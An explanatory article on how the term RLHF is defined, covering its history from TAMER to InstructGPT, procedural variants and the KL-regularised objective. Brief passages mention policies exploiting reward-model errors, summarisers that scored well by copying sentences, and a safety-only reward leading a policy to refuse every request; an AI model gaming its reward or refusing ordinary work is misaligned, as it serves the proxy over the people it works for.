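# Is RLHF one algorithm or a family of methods? How the term is defined, and what its vagueness costs

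## How a language model is trained on human comparisons, and how the method got its name

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it, such as doing a backflip or giving a helpful answer. Researchers first tried the idea on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and said it had trained the model using RLHF.

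People do not all mean the same thing by "RLHF". Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how the training works, so this section explains that first.

### From a rater's click to a changed model

Given a passage of text, a language model estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the passage and repeating. Developers first pretrain the model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, supplied George W. Bush and then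 continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning is the first part of that further training. Developers collect prompts with good responses, many of them written by people, and continue the next-token training on these examples alone. The model learns to answer prompts, but it gets no information about which of two passable answers is better.

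Human raters compare answers to the same prompt. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) uses the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old." Answer A explains that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing in 1969" and that astronauts descended to collect samples. In answer B, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around on the moon and come home safely. If a rater picks B, that choice becomes a pairwise preference label, a record that B beat A for this prompt.

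Raters cannot judge every answer that a model will write during training. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict the clicks. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

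This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, and chess ratings work in much the same way. If the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0, it predicts that the rater will pick B with probability 0.38. The rater picked B, so the training step raises B's score and lowers A's by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. Lambert (2025) puts the typical amount of data around the time of ChatGPT's release at roughly 100,000 comparisons. After training on that many, the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, and it may have learned that six-year-olds need short words.

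The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward for what it did, and shifts towards the behaviour that brought more reward. The rule by which it acts is called its policy. Here the policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. At each step the language model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person needs to read these responses. For the moon prompt, answers like B score well, so the language model starts to produce more of them.

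Left alone, this tends to go wrong. The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, and a policy under enough pressure will find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. They measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the reference model's. The full target is

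$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π with the subscript "ref" the reference model. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting.

Some made-up numbers show what the KL penalty does. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the reference model gives B 30% of the time, B gets a reward of 1 and A gets 0, and β is 0.5. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.30 with no penalty. Always answering B gives a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.40. Answering B three times in four gives an average reward of 0.75 minus a penalty of 0.21, for a total of 0.54, which is about the best available. So the trained model still sometimes gives A, the Apollo lecture, which is the intended effect of the penalty.

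This is a simplified kind of reinforcement learning. In the usual language-model set-up, as Lambert points out, the whole response gets a single score and has no effect on the next prompt. A robot's action, by contrast, changes the situation in which it has to act next. Early work on human feedback mostly dealt with this harder case, in which agents had to act repeatedly.

### Learning from a trainer's praise

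Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A human trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent fits a model that predicts this feedback from the situation and the action, then takes the action it predicts the trainer will like most. It does not maximise a sum of future rewards, as reinforcement learning agents normally do. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects before pressing the key. The agent can therefore treat each key press as a direct rating of the action, and learning to predict it is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

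Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. A conventional reinforcement learning agent that Knox and Stone built for the same game cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. TAMER's advantage was mainly speed, since search methods that needed thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Nineteen people also trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The car acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the agent spread the credit for each of the trainer's key presses over its actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

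MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, thought that TAMER interpreted its trainers' feedback wrongly. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, by praising or punishing each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The dog was scripted to behave badly, tolerably or well for two rounds, depending on the group, and then to take the same tolerable route in the third. People whose dog had been bad gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 from people whose dog had been tolerable all along, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. People were apparently praising the dog for doing better than it had before.

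Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), builds this in by treating each piece of feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the agent's current behaviour. It uses that estimate directly to update the policy, without a model of the trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to teach five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

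Neither system fits the moon-landing procedure very well. TAMER learns a model of human approval, but its inventors say it differs from reinforcement learning in what the agent maximises. COACH updates its policy with a standard reinforcement learning method but has no reward model. People were combining these components in different ways years before anyone used the abbreviation RLHF.

### Rankings in place of scores

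TAMER and COACH both need the trainer to grade behaviour on an absolute scale. In 2011, two groups independently dropped that requirement. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues credit both groups with introducing preference-based reinforcement learning.

The first group worked on swarms of robots. An engineer can describe what the swarm should do, but cannot easily turn that into a reward for a single robot or demonstrate the right behaviour by hand. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, then uses that estimate to build the next policy it demonstrates. A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a way to choose which policy to demonstrate next, so that the expert had fewer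 policies to rank. It learned a competent policy on Mountain Car and on a cancer-treatment test problem from a couple of dozen rankings.

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, also used rankings, but no person supplied them. According to Akrour and colleagues, the algorithm tries each action in a given state, follows the current policy to the end of the episode, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. The motive was that numerical rewards are often missing or, as Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) put it in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, "defined arbitrarily" to suit the algorithms. The older name, "preference-based", therefore describes the form of the signal without specifying who or what produces it, a difference from "human feedback" that is easy to miss when people treat the two names as synonyms.

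Most people now cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017) as the start of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the basic approach of Akrour's group, which they scaled up to deep neural networks. Their method runs three processes at the same time. The first runs the policy in its environment and uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to improve it against the current predicted reward. The second picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them. The third fits a reward predictor to all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry model modified to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

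Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agents to come close to agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning because the raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. For an Atari game, the labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25.

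In one control experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training and none afterwards, and performance was poor. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, so they repeated the same volley endlessly. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the policy changes.

Christiano and colleagues' method lacked much of the procedure used for language models. Its policies started from random parameters, so there was no supervised fine-tuning and no reference model to stay close to. The team used two different reinforcement learning algorithms and wrote that any algorithm suited to the domain would do.

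### A name that came after the method

Christiano and colleagues did not call their 2017 work "preference-based reinforcement learning", although Kaufmann and colleagues write that they did. The phrase appears in the paper only in the reference list, in the titles of other people's work. The group clearly drew on the preference-based school, but they wrote of "human preferences", of behaviours "learned from human feedback", and of earlier research on "reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings". Five months earlier, MacGlashan and colleagues had written of "Reinforcement learning (RL) from human trainer feedback", which differs from the modern name only by the word "trainer".

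When AI companies began applying the method to language models, around 2019, people regularly called it "reinforcement learning from human preferences", according to Lambert. The current name, "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF), appeared in December 2021 in a paper from the AI company Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) mentions RLHF as one use for the preference models it studies, and cites Christiano's paper for it. Three months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same term and citation for the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. By April the phrase was in a paper's title, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). ChatGPT's announcement then introduced the term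 to a wider public.

Writers have since applied the name to earlier work. Lambert lists TAMER under the heading "RLHF before language models". History is therefore a poor guide to what the term ought to mean. The phrase itself leads back to 2021 and language models, the citations to 2017 and a method with no fine-tuning stage, and the idea at least to 2009 and TAMER, an agent whose inventors distinguished it from reinforcement learning.

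The term RLHF now has three senses. The narrowest is a three-stage procedure of supervised fine-tuning, then training a reward model on human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. A second sense is the objective, reward minus a KL penalty, whichever algorithm is used to optimize it. The broadest covers any training in which human feedback sets the goal. The senses differ on whether the method must use reinforcement learning, whether it must learn a separate reward model, and whether the feedback must come from people.

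## The view that RLHF is one three-stage procedure

People who use RLHF to mean a three-stage procedure can cite a precise description of it. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, Ouyang and colleagues number the stages, draw them in a diagram and list the data sizes and settings. Teaching material follows their description closely. Lambert calls the three steps the "canonical" post-training method from around the time ChatGPT came out. Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained model into a finished product. Bergmann's glossary page for IBM, *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, defines RLHF as training a reward model on direct human feedback and then using it to improve an AI agent through reinforcement learning.

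A definition by procedure is also easy to apply. Anyone with a description of how a company trained its model can check whether the three stages are there. It is harder to say what a definition as broad as "training on human feedback" would exclude.

### InstructGPT step by step

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. These contractors wrote some of the prompts, and the rest came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website.

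In the first step, contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these demonstrations, going through the data 16 times. Judged by prediction error on held-out examples, the model was overfitting after the first pass, but people preferred the answers it gave after more passes.

The second step used about 33,000 prompts. For each one, a contractor ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the full set contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise preference labels, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped. Ranking takes less time than comparing pairs one at a time because the contractor reads the prompt only once.

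The reward model learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model. In its original form, each item has a positive strength s, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. A neural network more naturally produces scores that can be negative, so the strength becomes e raised to the power of the score r. The result is again the logistic function σ of the gap between the scores:

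$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If two answers score 2 and 0, their strengths are e² (about 7.39) and e⁰ (1). The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is then 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

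In this formula, x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the contractor ranked higher, y_l is the one ranked lower, θ is the reward model's parameters and K is the number of answers in the ranking. In the example with scores 2 and 0, the loss is 0.13 if the contractor preferred the first answer and 2.13 if they preferred the second. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap between the scores equals the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome. That is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so a reward model learns mostly from the pairs it gets wrong.

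The fraction in front of the loss gives every prompt the same weight, however many answers the contractor ranked. Ouyang and colleagues also had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in training. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer from a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs.

To test how well reward models predict the choices of people they were not trained on, the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% by those left out. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models probably could not have done much better.

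The third step is reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no new human labels. The policy starts as a supervised fine-tuned model and generates 256,000 answers over the run, or about eight per prompt, which the reward model scores.

The algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. A second network, the value function, supplies the expectation. For a language model, an action is one token. The policy should then raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower it for the others, but large changes based on one batch of samples can wreck the policy. PPO limits them with a clipped objective:

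$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

A is the estimated advantage of token a after the text so far, s. The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the sample. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of +1. Raising the probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not improve it more. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. But if the probability has risen to 0.15, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the full penalty of −1.5 applies.

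Schulman and colleagues scored variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version with clipping at an ε of 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no clipping or other limit averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the clipped objective to introduce PPO.

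InstructGPT's training also had the KL penalty, which is easy to confuse with the clip. The clip compares the policy with a recent copy of itself, which is updated as training proceeds, while the KL penalty compares it with the frozen reference model. A policy could satisfy the clip at each of thousands of small steps and still end up far from where it began. Bergmann confuses the two, describing the clip as a limit on how far the policy can move from a frozen copy of the initial model.

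Ouyang and colleagues added one more term. After plain PPO training, the models did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers therefore mixed in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data, which gives this full objective:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

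The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, with β set to 0.02. The second part rewards the policy for still predicting pretraining text well, with a weight γ of 27.8. Adding the second part recovered much of the lost performance, although the models still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well, because it reduced the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores. "InstructGPT" refers by default to models trained with the second part included.

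For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

### What the contractors preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning alone, and also rated every answer from 1 to 7. They preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. When they compared the largest models directly, they chose InstructGPT's answer over GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to get it to follow instructions.

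The judges had also supplied the training labels, so the models might have learned their particular tastes. The researchers hired a second group that had produced no training data, and it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The test prompts may also have been unfair to GPT-3, because people had written them for an instruction-following model. Results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself.

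The largest InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline 73% of the time, a less famous result that matters more for the three-stage view. Both models had learned from the contractors' demonstrations, so most of that margin presumably comes from the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The comparison is not entirely clean, because the model that entered reinforcement learning had made only two passes through the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in. Still, the later stages clearly add something to the first. The result does not show that PPO was needed, since the test did not compare it with other ways of using the same reward model.

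### How other RLHF work departs from the procedure

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure followed two earlier OpenAI projects, and they used the name RLHF for both. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained larger models to summarise Reddit posts. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* appeared a month after the InstructGPT paper, and *Llama 2*, Meta's report on a family of chat models, followed in 2023. The table compares all five papers.

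| Work | Where reinforcement learning starts | Human labels | Reward model | Optimisation | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Model fine-tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations | Rankings of four to nine answers | One | PPO, KL penalty, pretraining mix | Mostly one |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pretrained model, without demonstrations of the task | Best of four | One, retrained 19 times during reinforcement learning | PPO, with a fixed or self-adjusting KL penalty | Continuous in the main summarisation runs |
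| Stiennon and colleagues | Model fine-tuned on Reddit users' own summaries | Better of two | A succession, each trained on all labels so far | PPO, KL penalty | Several large batches |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Model trained to act as if it had a fixed prompt | Better of two, or the more harmful of two | One at a time, retrained roughly weekly | PPO, almost no KL penalty | About five weeks of updates |
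| *Llama 2* | Model fine-tuned on 27,540 demonstrations | Better of two, with four grades of strength | Two, for helpfulness and safety | Rejection sampling at first, PPO added later | Five versions |

Some of these differences look too small to justify a new name for the method. Picking the best of four answers requires a slightly different loss, which compares the chosen answer with the other three at once. With only two answers, that loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry form. Meta's researchers subtracted a margin from the score gap when a rater called one answer much better, so that the reward model would push those two scores further apart. Lambert reports that they dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it no longer helped much.

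Leaving out the demonstrations is more serious. Ziegler and colleagues found that the same reinforcement learning produced quite different summarisers depending on whether the models were first fine-tuned on example summaries. Their main models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and 71% of the sentences they produced for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles were copied whole from the source. With fine-tuning first, the figures fell to 6% and 30%. Raters preferred the copying models' summaries of Reddit posts 80% of the time, apparently because copied sentences are usually true and easy for a hurried rater to check.

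Anthropic's team also used no demonstrations. Instead, it used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though a fixed prompt, here a set of exemplary conversations, preceded every request. The researchers described this as "much more like simple prompting" and contrasted it with InstructGPT's supervised stage. They set the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0.001 and suspected they could have omitted the penalty.

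They put more weight on repetition. Roughly every week they trained a new policy, had people compare its answers, and used the new labels to train the next reward model. To check that any gain came from fresher labels rather than more labels, they trained two models on equally large datasets. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons, gathered mostly from the original model. The other combined about 15,000 of those with about 15,000 each from an intermediate stage and the weekly rounds. Raters clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture, so running the three stages only once would have produced a worse assistant.

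### What the definition settles

If the definition requires everything that Ouyang and colleagues did, it describes InstructGPT and almost nothing else. Requiring demonstrations excludes Anthropic's assistant and the summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues mainly studied. Requiring a single pass excludes all four other projects, and arguably InstructGPT too, because some of its comparisons involved answers from earlier PPO-trained policies. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the second and third steps "can be iterated continuously". They also treated the pretraining mix as optional, reporting results with and without it.

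Sources disagree on which stages the name covers. Bergmann counts four phases, starting with pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues count three steps: collecting comparisons, training the reward model and optimising the policy. The supervised model is their starting point rather than a step. In *Llama 2*, developers apply RLHF to a model after fine-tuning it. Anthropic's researchers list the essential steps as collecting feedback, preference modelling and "RLHF training", which makes RLHF only the last step. Lambert presents the three-step recipe but describes step three as training the instruction-tuned model "with RLHF".

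A defender of the narrow view can fairly answer that RLHF is one procedure whose details vary. Each project in the table collects human comparisons of a language model's answers, fits a reward model to them and uses its scores to improve the language model. The projects also share a lineage, and in OpenAI's case many of the same people. On this reading, the definition fixes those three steps and their order. It leaves open the format of the labels, the number of reward models, the strength of the KL penalty, the pretraining mix and the number of rounds. PPO can count as the usual choice for the last step without being required. PPO itself also varies, since Schulman and colleagues introduced it as a "family" of methods that includes a version with a KL penalty in place of the clip.

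This reply is reasonable and accounts for most of the cases, but it gives up the first of the three stages. Supervised fine-tuning becomes a common preparation for RLHF, which leaves a two-stage method of learning a reward and then optimising it. That method fits Bergmann's one-sentence definition better than it fits the four-phase description further down the same page.

The reply also needs a rule for telling a detail from a change of method, and Llama 2 makes that hard. Meta's researchers used no PPO until the fourth of the five versions they labelled "RLHF". They used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developers fine-tune the model on those picks. The researchers classed this as a reinforcement learning algorithm, though its training step is the same kind of supervised learning as in stage one. If RLHF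 requires PPO or something close to it, then most of Meta's RLHF models were not RLHF. Counting them as RLHF means defining the last stage by its aim, a higher score from the reward model, rather than by its procedure.

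## The view that RLHF is a mathematical objective

If the last stage counts as RLHF because of its aim, RLHF might be defined by that aim alone. On this view, RLHF is the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected reward minus KL penalty, and PPO and rejection sampling are two ways to solve it. Lambert calls this the "core objective" of RLHF and presents the algorithms as techniques for optimising it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the objective as a numbered definition and its solution as a theorem.

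The attraction is that the problem has an exact answer, so researchers can ask how far any algorithm falls short of it.

### The objective and its solution

For a single prompt x, the objective written out as a sum over responses is:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[\, r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) \Big]$$

To solve it, rewrite the reward r as β log exp(r/β), so that all three terms in the bracket are logarithms and combine into one:

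$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The numerators are positive but do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution, π*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

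The policy affects only the second term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π*. Any other policy falls short of the maximum value by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight when β = 1 | Solution when β = 1 | Solution when β = 0.5 |
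|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 × e² = 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

With β at 1, the weights add up to 2.79, and dividing each by that total gives the solution, a policy that scores 1.03 on the objective. The untrained reference model scores 0.70, its average reward. A policy that always gave the best answer, C, would score 0.39, less than the untrained model, because a penalty of 1.61 is subtracted from its reward of 2.

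Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. For that reason, InstructGPT's 0.02 and Anthropic's 0.001 are not directly comparable.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Developers know the form of the solution but still need an algorithm to approximate it.

### What theorists define, and what they can then prove

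Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, aimed to define RLHF formally in a way that matched practice. They modelled it as a contextual bandit, a single-step decision problem in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), takes an action (the whole response) and gets a reward. The important addition was the KL penalty. Earlier RLHF theory, they wrote, had simply maximised reward, which makes the best policy deterministic. A policy that maximised a safety reward this way would tend to refuse every request.

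Their r is the "ground-truth" reward, which they assume determines the probabilities of people's choices through the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert's r is the reward model, which estimates that reward. The formulas look the same, but a policy could maximize Lambert's objective by exploiting the reward model's mistakes and still do badly on theirs.

Theorists also specify what data the learner can get. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, where the learner has a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, where it can collect more comparisons as the policy changes. Xiong and colleagues add a hybrid setting, where the learner starts with a fixed dataset and then gathers new labels. Their example is Llama 2, whose developers started with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons.

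Offline and online learners should handle uncertainty in opposite ways. An offline learner cannot check whether an unusual answer deserves its high score, so the offline algorithm of Xiong and colleagues subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward. They prove that its shortfall against any other policy depends on how well the dataset covers the answers that policy would give. An online learner can try answers whose reward is uncertain, since new labels will correct its mistakes.

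Even the terms "online" and "offline" are used inconsistently. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, name PPO as the most representative online algorithm, while Xiong and colleagues write of "offline PPO". Both descriptions could fit InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, which was online in the sense that the policy kept generating new answers, but offline in Chi and colleagues' sense because no person compared those answers.

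Zhao and colleagues also proved that the KL penalty reduces the number of samples a learner needs to get within ε of the best policy. That number grows as 1/ε² without the penalty but as 1/ε with it, once ε is small enough and provided the reference model's answers are varied enough. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

The three-answer example gives some idea of why. Suppose β is 1 and the reward model overrates C by 0.1. The policy that is optimal for these wrong rewards falls about 0.0012 short of the true optimum. If the reward model overrates C by 0.2, the shortfall is about 0.0049, four times as much. When the error is small, the probabilities shift only slightly, and the loss grows with the square of the error. A policy with no KL penalty picks the answer with the highest score, so a small error can change its choice and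 reduce its true reward by as much as the error itself.

The accompanying lower bound shows where this advantage stops. Leaving out constants, every algorithm needs at least this many samples on some problem:

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\log N}{\beta\,\epsilon},\; \frac{\log N}{\epsilon^2} \right\}$$

N measures how many different reward functions the learner has to tell apart. The first term is smaller only when ε is below β, so a weak penalty helps only a learner that is already very accurate. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) restates the bound for learning from preferences and treats it as the limit for training without privacy protection.

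Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, showed that the KL penalty can also remove the need for deliberate exploration. In each round, their online algorithm samples one answer from its current estimate of the optimal policy and one from the reference model, gets a preference label and updates the estimate. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T. In ordinary bandit problems the shortfall grows at least as √T, and an algorithm that always acted on its current estimates could get stuck on a bad action. The KL penalty prevents this because, when rewards are between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any answer stays within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference model's, so no answer the reference model can produce is ever ruled out.

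This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the bound Wu and colleagues prove contains the same factor, e^(1/β). With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and if its rewards ran from 0 to 1, the factor would be e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem establishes how the shortfall grows, but a factor that large would make it almost useless for estimating the shortfall in a real training run.

Theorists have since extended the fast rate beyond single-step problems. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers tasks in which actions affect later situations. It proves that no algorithm, even one that chooses where to sample, can improve on the paper's rate by more than logarithmic factors.

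Other results concern the reward model alone. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of d features. With n comparisons, the best achievable error is proportional to d/n, or to k log(d/k)/n if only k of the features matter to people. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, this reduces the error from 1,000/n to about 46/n, ignoring constants.

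All of these results need a defined objective, because "within ε of the best policy" has no meaning until "best" is defined. But training code does not optimise exactly the quantity in the theorems. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses the common practice of estimating the KL penalty from sampled answers and capping extreme values of the log-ratio. The cap makes training less noisy but changes the objective, and the resulting error does not disappear with more data.

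### The objective as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the objective arises more naturally from Bayesian inference than from reinforcement learning. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it explains some evidence, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π* has the same form, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

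The derivation requires rewards of zero or below so that the evidence is a proper probability. In the three-answer example with β at 1, subtracting 2 from every reward gives −2, −1 and 0 without changing the solution's probabilities. Exponentiating these rewards gives 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can stand for the probability that each answer is acceptable. The posterior, which is the reference model's distribution of answers given that the answer is acceptable, is again 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

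The Bayesian account also explains why the KL penalty is needed even with a perfect reward model, because the goal is an updated distribution over texts rather than a single best text. The usual account, by contrast, treats the penalty as protection against a flawed reward model. Korbak and colleagues point out that plain reward maximisation collapses onto the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks.

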